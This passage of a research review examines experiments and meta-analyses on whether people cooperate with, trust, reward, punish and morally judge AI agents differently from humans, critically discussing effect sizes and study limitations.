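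Participants showed no sign of coldness towards the AI in their chats. They made friendly or emotional remarks in 19% of their chats with the AI and 9% of their chats with humans, though the difference was not statistically reliable. They also discussed the payoffs more often with the AI. Their messages to humans were very short, perhaps partly because they had only 40 seconds.

#### The missing comparison

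No human pairs played in silence, so the experiment can't measure the machine penalty in silent games. The 49% figure looks like exploitation, since the AI opened almost every silent game by cooperating and the human nearly always defected first when cooperation broke down. But people might have defected just as often against a silent human.

In the earlier experiment with human pairs, people cooperated in only 26% of rounds when they could not talk. That figure is not a fair comparison either, because one move in ten registered wrongly, which made cooperation riskier. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge this, yet they also write that the machine penalty disappears with communication. Their results support the claim that there was no clear penalty with communication, but do not show that there was one without it.

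### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,152 participants in which conversation alone was not enough to close the gap. People cooperated less with purely cooperative language model agents than with humans, even though the agents could talk.

Before each choice, participants exchanged messages twice with a new partner, knowing whether it was a human or an AI agent. The researchers made each agent selfish, cooperative or fair. Selfish agents acted only to increase their own payoff, and cooperative agents tried to help their partner. Fair agents gave slightly more weight to their own interest than to the common one.

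People cooperated about as much with fair agents as with humans (*d* = −0.11, which could be due to chance). They cooperated clearly less with cooperative agents (*d* = −0.52) and less still with selfish ones, where the gap was almost one standard deviation. Defecting on a selfish agent is sensible self-protection, but people also exploited the cooperative agents, which always kept their promises and which participants rated as more trustworthy, likable and fair than humans.

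Anwar and Georgalos, by contrast, found that participants cooperated readily with a very cooperative AI, probably because it could retaliate. A player who betrayed GPT-5.2 had to face it again in the next round, and it usually defected in return. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a player who betrayed a cooperative agent moved on to another partner. Agreeing on a plan may secure cooperation with an AI only when breaking the agreement has consequences for the player.

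That explanation does not cover the fair agents, which also could not retaliate against a partner they would never meet again. Wang and colleagues argue that these agents established cooperation as a social norm. They asked participants to guess how often others in the same condition had cooperated, with a bonus for accuracy. The guesses were highest in the group with fair agents, even higher than in the group with human partners. The guesses were split in the group with cooperative agents, as if some participants thought it normal to cooperate in return and others thought it normal to exploit the agents.

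Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and cooperation was highest with agents that broke them occasionally. The three kinds of agent also differed in what they said and how they reasoned, so the researchers can't attribute the result to the broken promises alone, and it doesn't show that an AI should break promises to win respect.

Even the fair agents may not have received equal treatment. Participants expected others to cooperate more with fair agents than with humans, but did not do so themselves. The researchers suggest that people may follow a norm less strictly when their partner is a machine. Participants also generally broke their promises more often with agents than with humans. Fair agents reached agreements to cooperate more often than humans did and wrote clearer, more courteous messages, so, as with GPT-5.2, better conduct may have made up for a remaining penalty.

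### One AI among three people

The gap can also be absent when participants don't talk. In the public goods game run by Mutzner and colleagues, three people and one bot played ten rounds without talking, and the bot's label made no detectable difference. The researchers had predicted that groups would cooperate less when the bot was labeled as AI.

Instead, people gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, and tended to stay close to their own previous contribution. Contributions began at around 40 to 50 tokens out of 100 and slowly declined. These patterns were much the same under both labels, as were people's views on how much a member ought to give and their choices in a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards with another member of the group.

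The main limitation is that participants saw only the group's total after each round, so they could not tell what the fourth player had contributed. People did not reliably contribute more with a bot that gave all its tokens every round than with one that gave nothing. If they barely responded to how the bot played, it is not surprising that they also didn't respond to whether the fourth player was a bot or a human.

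The game also gave people no way to treat the AI worse without hurting the two other humans, because a player who keeps a token reduces everybody's share of the pot equally. Someone with no concern for the AI might contribute almost as much as usual for the sake of the humans. In the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, by contrast, participants who believed all their partners were machines cooperated less, and only a combination of rewards and punishments closed the gap.

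The analysis also treats the 236 participants as independent, although they played in about 80 groups and reacted to one another, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The test that put the label's effect at under 5 tokens adjusts for what players and their groups had given in the previous round. If the label slightly lowered contributions in every round, it would lower those earlier contributions too, and the adjustment would hide part of its effect.

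Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their result in their paper's revised title, which calls the equivalence "bounded" and specifies "anonymous aggregate feedback". They argue that many real settings, such as markets and large online communities, are similar because nobody can see who contributed what. The result is relevant to those settings, but it is weak evidence about a workplace where everyone can see which tasks the AI did.

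### Whether conversation removes a bias

Conversation could close a gap by correcting a false belief about what the AI will do, making people feel bound by a promise, or giving them a selfish reason to cooperate. Only some of these would change how much people care about the AI itself.

Finding out whether there was a gap to close requires four cooperation rates. Let *H* stand for cooperation with a human and *A* for cooperation with an AI, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with chat. The effect of chat on the machine penalty is then

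(*H*₀ − *A*₀) − (*H*₁ − *A*₁).

Anwar and Georgalos found cooperation rates of 49% with an AI without chat, 85% with an AI with chat, and 76% between humans with chat. They did not measure cooperation between humans without chat. If that rate had been 60%, chat would have turned an 11-point penalty for the AI into a bonus of about 8 points. If it had been 45%, the AI would have had no penalty even without chat.

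Even with the fourth number, an equal rate of cooperation would not prove that people regard AI agents and humans equally. When cooperation pays, most people cooperate whether or not they care about their partner. To test whether they care, researchers could have the same people then play a silent one-shot game with a new AI or a new human, in which defection is profitable and nobody can retaliate. If conversation had changed how people regard AI agents, they should treat the new AI like the new human. If the gap returned, conversation would have changed only how they treated the AI they had talked to.

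The closest existing evidence points to the second possibility. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment talked with a series of cooperative agents, thought well of them and kept exploiting them. People who played 50 silent rounds with Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' bots also remained reluctant to cooperate. Neither experiment tested whether the effects of a successful conversation carry over to the next AI.

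A gap that appears only in encounters without communication can still be a bias, and such encounters are common outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues cite research in which drivers at a junction were more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to a human driver. The driver has no chance to agree on a plan with the car first and will probably never encounter it again.

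## How large the gap is when the experiments are pooled

Averaging many experiments in a meta-analysis helps separate a consistent gap from chance variation in a single sample. Zhou and colleagues published one in May 2026 that combines 468 effect sizes from 146 studies, covering generosity, guilt, trust and play in economic games.

### Which experiments the researchers pooled

In February 2024 the researchers searched four databases for peer-reviewed articles in English published since 2000. They screened 11,456 records, read 815 articles in full and kept 122, which reported 162 studies. Sixteen studies measured kinds of response that appeared in too few studies to average.

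A study qualified if healthy adults dealt one-to-one with AI and human partners that had the same task, role and level of performance. Imagined encounters counted, for example when participants read about a conversation with a chatbot and said how they would respond. Studies in which people only rated finished work, such as Zhang and Gosline's experiment on advertisements, did not count.

An earlier meta-analysis had combined feelings, task performance and physiological reactions into a single measure of social influence. Such an average can hide a gap in one response behind the absence of a gap in another. Zhou and colleagues therefore sorted responses into 23 types and averaged each type separately. In a simplified version of their method, the average effect is

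*ĝ* = Σ*wᵢgᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1/(*vᵢ* + *τ*²).

Here *gᵢ* is the result of study *i*, *vᵢ* is its sampling variance, which is smaller in larger studies, and *τ*² measures how much the true effect varies between studies. Larger studies get more weight, but the weights become more equal when the true effect varies a lot, because even a very large study measures the effect only in its own setting.

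### The average gaps

| Response | Average gap (*g*) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour (helping or sharing) | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement (moral acts, intentions and guilt) | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Subjective trust (what people say) | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
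| Strategic play in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioural trust (what people risk) | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

The gaps in prosocial behaviour, moral engagement, responsibility and competence are distinguishable from zero, but the gaps in both kinds of trust and in strategic play are not. Responsibility includes blame as well as credit, so a negative value for it does not necessarily mean that people treated the AI worse.

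The largest of these gaps, −0.65 for prosocial behaviour, is easier to picture as a probability. If generosity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the chance that a random person facing an AI is more generous than a random person facing a human is

Φ(*g*/√2) = Φ(−0.65/1.41) ≈ 0.32,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. So the person facing the AI is the more generous one about 32% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The ends of the interval correspond to 28% and 37%. These figures are approximate, because gifts in dictator games tend to cluster at nothing and at half.

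For trust and strategic play, the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". The data fit "no difference" about 13 times better for behavioural trust, 4 times better for strategic play and 3 times better for subjective trust. However, for "some difference" the researchers assumed a 50% chance that the gap was larger than 0.7 in either direction, so a true gap of −0.1 would fit that assumption badly too. The results are good evidence against a large gap, but people may still play slightly less cooperatively with AI agents or trust them slightly less.

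### Why people can trust an AI without being generous to it

People can trust a partner for selfish reasons. An investor may hand her savings to a program only because she expects a good return. But a gift in a dictator game benefits only the recipient, so someone who expects machines to perform well but cares little about them will trust an AI and give it nothing.

The American trust games reported by Karpus and colleagues show this pattern. First players, who could gain from a partner's cooperation, trusted AI and humans about equally. Second players, who could only lose money by being fair, repaid an AI less than half as often as they repaid a human.

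The pooled results best fit the guilt account, which predicts that people will be less generous and feel less guilt towards machines, but trust them no less. The expectation view predicts a gap in trust but none in dictator games. Participants also rated AI agents as less competent than humans who performed equally well, yet on average they relied on both about equally.

Expectations may still matter for trust. Behavioural trust results varied considerably between studies, so an average near zero may combine experiments in which people expected more of the AI with others in which they expected less. In the ChatGPT experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, which was too recent to be included in the pooled analysis, first players trusted ChatGPT less than humans. The effect size was about −0.24, which is below the pooled interval for the average study.

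The in-group view predicts the gap in sharing too, but it also predicts that people will identify more with humans than with AI agents. Zhou and colleagues found no such difference in what they call social alignment, which includes merging one's identity with a partner's, taking advice and imitating movements (*g* = −0.004, from 22 studies). This is only modest evidence against the in-group view, because people may copy a partner's movements or take its advice without feeling loyal to it.

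The researchers conclude that people value AI agents about as much as humans as means to an end, but care less about them for their own sake. They cite the ball-tossing game as evidence that people care somewhat. Participants compensated an excluded bot, but less than participants in other studies compensated an excluded human.

The gap in generosity may partly reflect who gets the money, whereas this conclusion assumes that it reflects how people regard the machine. The researchers tested whether many features of the experiments affected the gaps, but who received the machine's earnings was not one of them. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, only about 40% of the gap remained when a person received the earnings. If the same were true of the pooled studies, the gap in prosocial behaviour would shrink from −0.65 to about −0.26. This is a rough guess, because some of the pooled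 studies measured help in joint tasks instead of gifts of money.

### Where the gaps shrink

The situation made a clear difference to how people rated their partners. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the meta-analysis, gives the figures for separate groups of studies.

| Response | Type of study | Average gap (*g*) | Studies |
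|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Imagined encounter | −0.63 | 9 |
| Responsibility | Real encounter | −0.19 | 3 |
| Likeability | Partners looked different | −0.54 | 17 |
| Likeability | Partners looked the same | −0.06 | 11 |
| Competence | Partners looked different | −0.61 | 15 |
| Competence | Partners looked the same | −0.17 | 8 |

People who imagined an encounter attributed much less responsibility to the AI than to a human. Across three studies of real encounters, the gap was smaller and not distinguishable from zero, but the interval was wide (−0.59 to 0.21). All the imagined encounters took place online and all the real ones in a laboratory, so the setting could also explain the difference. Ratings of rapport, empathy and attention to the customer's needs showed a gap of −0.71 across five studies of imagined encounters and no reliable gap across twelve studies of real ones. Studies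 of blame that rely on written stories may therefore exaggerate how differently people would judge an AI and a human they had actually dealt with.

The results for appearance suggest that some of the apparent reaction to AI is a reaction to a robot's body or a cartoonish face. When the partners looked the same, which is closer to a label-only comparison, people liked them about equally and the competence gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. The disadvantage in perceived competence was also larger for physical robots (−0.67) than for virtual agents (−0.23).

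In one setting, where the two sides had opposing goals, participants were more satisfied with an AI than with a human (*g* = 0.49, from six studies). Zhou and colleagues suggest that AI could be useful as an assessor or negotiator, because facing a human opponent can make people anxious about being judged.

Participants' characteristics, such as age or continent, did not reliably change any of the gaps the researchers tested. But they did not run these tests for prosocial behaviour, moral engagement or strategic play, because the results within each of these types varied hardly more than chance would produce. The meta-analysis therefore does not contradict the finding that people in Japan and the United States differ in how often they exploit an AI.

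### How far the averages can be trusted

The most important average, the one for prosocial behaviour, comes from only ten effect sizes in nine studies, and a typical study in the whole pool had about 116 participants. With so few studies, a test for variation between them can easily miss real differences, so the consistency of the results is weaker support for a general lack of generosity than it seems.

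Unpublished results could also change this average. Researchers who find no gap may have more trouble publishing, and Zhou and colleagues did not search for unpublished work. They checked for signs of missing results only where they had at least ten studies, so they did not check prosocial behaviour or moral engagement. Their main findings held when they repeated their analyses without outliers, and again when they used estimates for incompletely reported results.

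The strategic play category mixes different motives. The researchers define it as any choice in an economic game that takes the other player's likely actions into account, whether the player wants to earn more, be fair or return a favour. Results from a stag hunt, where exploiting a cooperator brings no profit, can pull the average towards zero even if people exploit AI in a prisoner's dilemma. The average of −0.09 therefore doesn't rule out that people exploit cooperative machines.

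Most of the studies also involved a single encounter with one partner, so they provide little evidence about long working relationships or groups. None of the pooled studies used generative AI, because the ones the researchers found didn't meet their inclusion criteria. The averages describe how people treated robots, virtual characters and scripted programs, some of them controlled by a hidden person.

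Adding experiments with language models to the pool would not necessarily make the average more useful. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, the size of the gap depended on whether the agents were fair, selfish or always cooperative. An average across the three would depend mostly on how many agents of each kind the researchers tested.

### Pooled estimates for customers and drivers

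Two other meta-analyses cover narrower areas. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers tended to judge these systems less favourably than human staff, but chose them and bought from them about as readily. A customer who buys from a chatbot is serving her own interests, so this result fits the pattern for trust but is not evidence about generosity.

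Driving is closer to a social dilemma, because a driver who gives way loses a little time and someone else gains it. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2026) pools 27 samples with 5,778 participants and finds that people drive less cooperatively around self-driving cars than around human drivers (*g* = −0.19, interval −0.31 to −0.07). By the same conversion as before, a random driver facing a self-driving car would be more cooperative than a random driver facing a human driver about 45% of the time.

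The driving gap is less than a third of the pooled gap in prosocial behaviour. One possible reason is that a self-driving car may have passengers, so a driver who refuses to give way can delay a person. Drivers may also give way to avoid a collision, which they have reason to do whether a person or a computer is driving the other car.

More recent driving studies found more cooperation with self-driving cars. Zhou and colleagues expect people to rate AI agents better socially as they become familiar with language models, but doubt that people will also become more generous towards them, because more humanlike machines may make people think harder about what a machine is. The driving trend is a limited reason to question that prediction, since drivers may have become more considerate towards self-driving cars or may only have learned what to expect from them.

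## Whether people reward and punish AI agents as they do humans

Most of the pooled experiments measured how people treat an AI that has done them no harm. When an AI behaves selfishly, people have a reason to punish it, but the explanations for the gap lead to different predictions about whether they will. If people dislike AI agents as outsiders, they should punish them more harshly than humans for the same offence. If people think a machine has no feelings, they have no reason to try to make it suffer, so they should punish it only to change somebody's behaviour, or not at all. They should also see less reason to reward it.

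People may not always treat outsiders more harshly, because they sometimes expect more of their own group. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites an experiment in which people rejected offers from members of their own group more often than offers from outsiders. Lenient treatment of AI agents therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped seeing them as outsiders.

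### Unfair offers from computers

A person who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game gives up money to punish the proposer. Early experiments mostly found that people rejected unfair offers from computers less often than the same offers from humans. In *Money talks*, a brain-imaging study with 28 participants, people rejected 34% of offers from humans and 18% of those from computers. In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, which de Melo and colleagues summarise, a brain region associated with negative emotions responded more strongly to unfair offers from humans than to those from machines.

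These results suggest that people get less angry when nobody meant to insult them. Later findings are mixed. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, people accepted 53% of offers from a computer and 52% of offers from humans, and Treiman and colleagues found no reliable difference either. TechRound reports an experiment at University College Dublin in which 49.2% of people accepted ten cents from a supposed AI and 37.5% accepted it from a human. But the British participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a human.

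Part of the disagreement may come from who loses money when someone rejects an offer. In the ChatGPT experiment, a rejection took money from a real person, whereas in many older experiments, people who rejected a computer's offer lost only their own share.

Von Schenk and colleagues estimated how much a partner's kind or unkind move changed the weight people gave to that partner's earnings. The weight rose by 0.13 after a kind move by a human, but hardly changed after one by a machine whose earnings went to no person. The researchers conclude that people stop returning favours when there is no human behind the machine. However, the weight on a human's earnings also rose by 0.10 after an unkind move, so most of the increase after a kind move looks like general generosity rather than a reward for kindness.

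People's views about what is proper differ less between AI agents and humans than their behaviour does. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it was to reject various ultimatum offers, and paid them for matching the most common answer. Participants rated rejecting a low offer from a language model about as appropriate as rejecting one from a human. They also saw nothing wrong with a language model rejecting a human's offer on someone's behalf, although the researchers had expected people to object to a machine that enforces fairness.

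### Rewards and punishments in a public goods game

The ultimatum game lets people punish but not reward. Makovi and colleagues (2025) studied both reward and punishment in a public goods game with 1,988 Americans. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, worth ten cents in total, and the researchers multiplied contributions to the common pot by 1.6. They told players that the game could last up to 40 rounds, to keep them from turning selfish just before the end.

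All the players were human, but the researchers told some participants that their three partners were machines. They also varied what players learned and could do after each round. A reward cost the giver 4 tokens and gave the recipient 12, while a punishment cost the punisher 4 and took 12 from the player punished. The last column of the table shows how much less people contributed when they believed their partners were machines.

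| What players could see and do | Gap in contributions, in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions, and reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions about equally for supposed humans and supposed machines, so the gap remained. When players could choose between rewarding and punishing, there was no reliable gap.

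People who had both tools contributed 1.8 tokens more with supposed machines, and 1.0 token less with supposed humans, than people who had only one. The drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, about a third of the narrowing of the gap came from people cooperating less with humans. The remaining gap could also be as large as 2.3 tokens, close to the lower end of the range for the gap in the simplest version of the game.

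In a side experiment, Makovi and colleagues told some groups that only one or two of the other players were machines. These groups contributed as much as groups that believed everyone was human. Mutzner and colleagues similarly found that one bot's label made no detectable difference in a group of four.

#### How often people used rewards and punishments

In each of 20 rounds, each of the four players in a group could reward or punish the other three, so each group had 240 chances to do so. The table shows how many they used.

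| Action | Supposed humans | Supposed machines |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, when players could only reward | 73% | 47% |
| Reward, when players could also punish | 46% | 31% |
| Punish, when players could only punish | 2% | about 4% |
| Punish, when players could also reward | 3% | about 4% |

People clearly rewarded partners less when they believed those partners were machines. Some of this difference may be because players who believed they were among machines contributed less, and so gave each other less to reward.

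Withholding rewards also reduced players' earnings, by much more than the lower contributions did. Each reward creates a net gain of 8 tokens for the group, and each player can give three per round, for a maximum gain of 24 tokens. The fall in the reward rate from 73% to 47% therefore reduced earnings by about 6 tokens per player per round. Contributions were about 4 tokens lower, and each contributed token creates 0.6 of a token for the group, so this reduced earnings by about 2.4 tokens.

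This affects the paper's main conclusion that combining rewards and punishments eliminates the machine penalty. The combination closed the gap in contributions, but people still rewarded supposed machines less often than supposed humans (31% against 46%). By the same calculation, that difference cost each player about 3.6 tokens a round. Average bonuses were also lower with both tools ($3.83) than with rewards alone ($4.21), so an organisation that cares more about total gains than equal treatment might prefer to allow only rewards.

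Punishment was too rare for the researchers' statistical model to produce a result. The supposed machines were punished at a rate of 4% rather than 2%, as the dislike of outsiders would predict, but that amounts to about ten punishments in a whole game instead of five. They had also contributed less, which gave people more reason to punish them. Makovi and colleagues point out that punishment between humans can set off a cycle of retaliation. People may punish a machine more freely because they don't expect it to resent them.

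#### Why the combination worked

Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how players reacted to rewards. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three from supposed humans kept contributing about the same amount. People who had received them from supposed machines contributed less in the next round, as if to test whether the machines would keep rewarding them for less. This difference disappeared when punishment was also possible.

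On this account, the threat of punishment mattered more than punishment itself. People stopped trying to get away with giving machines less, though they did not become more considerate towards them. That fits the view that people follow their own interests more closely with a machine. It also resembles the finding in *Playing Against the Machine* that people readily cooperated with a chatbot that could retaliate.

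The researchers stress that this explanation is exploratory. They noticed the pattern in the data before testing it, and they had not predicted that combining the two tools would work better than using either alone. They also recruited people for different conditions on different days, which could have affected the results. Data collection ended on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

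### Whether punishing a bot earns trust

Punishment can also affect what other people think of the punisher. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, studied this in five experiments with 7,917 participants. The main experiment gave people one of four roles:

- A Beneficiary starts with nothing and makes no decisions.
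- A Helper either shares her money equally with the Beneficiary or keeps it all.
- A Punisher sees what the Helper did. If the Helper kept everything, the Punisher can give up a quarter of her own money to destroy half of the Helper's.
- A Trustor learns how either the Helper or the Punisher behaved, then decides how much money to send that player in a trust game.

The Trustor was always human, but a bot could play any of the other roles. The researchers measured the "trust gain" from an action by comparing how much of their money Trustors sent to players who took the action and to players who did not. The table's middle column shows the result when every player was human.

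| Measure | All human | One bot | The bot's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% | Beneficiary |
| Selfish Helpers punished | 48% | 27% | Beneficiary |
| Selfish Helpers punished | 48% | 42% | Helper |
| Trust gain from punishing | 21 points | 5 points | Beneficiary |
| Trust gain from punishing | 21 points | 19 points | Helper |
| Trust gain from punishing | 21 points | 19 points | Punisher |

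People punished selfish bots about as often as selfish humans (42% versus 48%). The difference could be due to chance, and the 95% interval runs from 13 points less punishment for bots to 2 points more. This is good evidence against the idea that people punish machines much more harshly because they dislike them, and it contradicts the idea that people see no point in punishing something without feelings. Participants in another of the five experiments did not think that bots want money, rating the claim about 26 out of 100, but they agreed that bots behave as if they do.

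Whether the victim was a human or a bot mattered much more than whether the offender was. People punished a human who had been selfish towards a bot far less often than one who had been selfish towards another human, and those who did so earned almost no trust for it. Participants seem to have held bots as well as humans to the rule "share with others", but enforced it mainly on behalf of humans.

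A person might punish a bot to show others that she cares about fairness. Given the 19-point gain in trust, this could benefit her, and Punishers knew when a Trustor would see their decision. In a separate experiment on norms, the share of people who said a Punisher ought to punish was highest when the selfish Helper was a bot.

The paper's introduction and discussion state that people earn less trust by punishing bots than by punishing humans. The results do not support this, because the gains of 19 and 21 points are statistically indistinguishable. The claim still reached the press in Dolan's (2023) *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives*.

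The punishment rates of over 40% in this experiment are consistent with the rates of 2% to 4% in the public goods game. The lower rates cover every chance to punish any player, including generous ones, whereas the higher rates cover only what people said they would do to a Helper who had kept everything. Players in the public goods game also had to face the same partners again.

### Punishing the people who use AI

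When an AI acts for somebody, people who object may direct their anger at its user. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) measured how much people will pay to reduce such a user's earnings.

Workers first counted small pictures in five grids, for example the frogs among pictures of broccoli, and earned 20 pence for each correct count. Some workers had no help, while others could press a button to see a correct answer from Google's Gemini model. A representative sample of 491 people in the United Kingdom then judged workers who had counted all five grids correctly and so earned a £1 bonus. Each judge had 40 pence and could keep it or spend some of it. Every penny spent destroyed five pence of a worker's bonus and gained the judge nothing.

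| Grids on which the worker used the model | Share of bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| No model available | 10% |
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 36% |

Destroying 36% of a bonus cost a judge only about 7 pence. The median judge destroyed 20% of the bonus of a worker who had used the model throughout, so some much harsher judges raised the average. Each judge also assessed workers at every level of use, which may have encouraged them to punish in proportion to use.

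In another version, judges saw only what workers reported about their use of the model. They destroyed 11.5% of the bonus of workers who reported no use, compared with 9.7% for workers they could see had not used it. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and Niszczota and Grützner attribute it to suspicion that some workers were lying. Workers who reported heavy use lost slightly less than workers whose heavy use judges could see.

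The judges were punishing people for how they had earned their money. The model had no earnings to lose and had done nothing wrong. Judges rated people who used the model more as lazier and less competent, and judges who gave these ratings also tended to destroy more money. Niszczota and Grützner therefore suggest that the anger is directed mainly at the user.

The experiment can't show that AI in particular caused this anger, because no worker got the answers from another person or an answer sheet. Judges might have punished any shortcut just as much. The results are good evidence that using AI can make a person unpopular, but very weak evidence of a bias against AI agents.

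Niszczota and Antoniou found a related objection to letting AI make decisions about other people's money. In their British experiment, 1,153 people rated ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. They rated even an equal split as less appropriate when the person dividing the money had left the decision to a language model. An equal split doesn't take advantage of anyone, so participants probably objected to the delegation itself.

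A person represented by an AI can also lose money because others treat her as they would treat an AI. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players labelled as AI earned £0.160 less per round than players labelled as human when the instructions described the AI as an independent agent. When the instructions said that the AI was acting for a human, they still earned £0.148 less. Knowing that a person would bear the loss did not noticeably reduce it, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest reduction. The opponents had no reason to resent the person for taking a shortcut, so the loss is closer to a bias against AI that falls on the person it represents.

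### What punishing a machine could achieve

Punishment can serve several purposes, and only some of them require an offender who can suffer. It can teach the offender to behave better, deter others, or show that a community takes a rule seriously.

Treiman and colleagues tested whether people will pay to teach an AI. In their first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers to split $10, half from an AI and half from humans, and received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others. In a second experiment, people did the same even when only strangers would face the AI, so they were willing to give up a few cents to make it fairer to somebody else.

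Punishing an AI system to improve its behavior works only if the system learns from the punishment. If a program never changes, fining the company that sells it might still help, because the company can rewrite or withdraw the program. Switching off a dangerous machine also protects people, and the machine doesn't have to suffer for this to work.

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that machines will create a "retribution gap", in which people want retribution but nobody deserves it. When someone causes serious harm, people want to find a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. As machines take over more tasks, they will cause more of the harm. But a machine can't deserve to suffer, and its makers and users may have taken every reasonable precaution.

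One objection is that somebody is often at fault. A company that ignores warnings about a faulty product is to blame, even if the product is an AI. The argument therefore applies only to harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. Such harm may become more common as AI systems act more independently, but the makers of an unpredictable system may be at fault for releasing it.

People may also want less retribution when a machine causes harm. In the pooled experiments, they attributed less responsibility to AI than to humans, and in several ultimatum games they reacted less strongly to a computer's unfair offers. But 42% of Punishers gave up money to punish a selfish bot. Some may have wanted to look fair, so their choices do not show that they wanted the bot to suffer.

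Philosophers who reject retribution might welcome the gap, because it could lead courts to focus on preventing harm and compensating victims. But people who want a culprit may blame whichever human was closest to the machine, such as an employee who approved its decision with no realistic chance of spotting the mistake.

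## How people judge AI agents in moral dilemmas

A person may object to an AI's part in a life-or-death decision because she thinks that no AI should make such decisions, that this AI made the wrong choice, or that it deserves blame for the harm that followed. These judgements don't always go together. For example, she may think that an AI should not decide whether to operate on a child, yet agree that operating was right and blame the hospital rather than the AI when the child dies.

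### Whether an AI should make the decision

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports a series of experiments in the United States and Canada, most with about 240 participants. Each participant read about either a human or a machine making a serious decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make it.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
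|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky operation, patient dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky operation, patient recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the story about the operation, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. Both make the same choice with the same result, so participants can't have objected to the computer merely because they expected it to choose differently. Participants found a computer that cured the boy about as acceptable as a doctor whose patient died, although these ratings come from separate experiments.

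Some of the comparisons favoured the human. The parole story compared a single computer with a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives, and stressed the victims' emotional testimony. The drone story described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", but when Bigman and Gray removed that description, the gap was almost as large (2.77 versus 1.65).

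Bigman and Gray argue that people object partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. Participants rated machines as less able than humans to think and plan, and almost unable to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap. But when the researchers gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it claim to feel emotions, people did not find its role reliably more acceptable. They suggest that a machine with feelings may also unsettle people, which would cancel out any benefit. The test was weak, because the voice raised ratings of HealthComp's ability to feel only from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5.

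Better performance had a much larger effect, at least when people could compare the two directly. When the doctor and HealthComp both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. The expectation view explains this change well, since most people dropped their objection once they had a good reason to expect better results. The other 28% still chose the doctor, even though he would fail five times as often. They may have doubted the figures, or wanted a human to decide even if the results were worse.

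Participants who rated only the doctor or only the computer did not find a 95% success rate more acceptable than a 75% one, so acceptability ratings may be a poor measure of what people would choose for a real patient.

### Moral advice from language models

People are more willing to let a machine advise than decide. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor advised by HealthComp.

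In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024), 299 Americans read moral judgements written by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4, but were not told the source. They rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When then asked which answers came from a computer, they guessed correctly more often than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers were better. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column.

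These results resemble those of the experiment on advertisements, in which people who did not know the source preferred the AI's texts. They show that people can admire an AI's written moral reasoning, but not that people would accept an AI as an adviser. People tend to trust an adviser less when they know it is an AI than when they know it is a human. They also distrust both human and AI advisers who recommend harming one person for the greater good, which is the advice they expect from an AI.

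### What people expect a robot to choose

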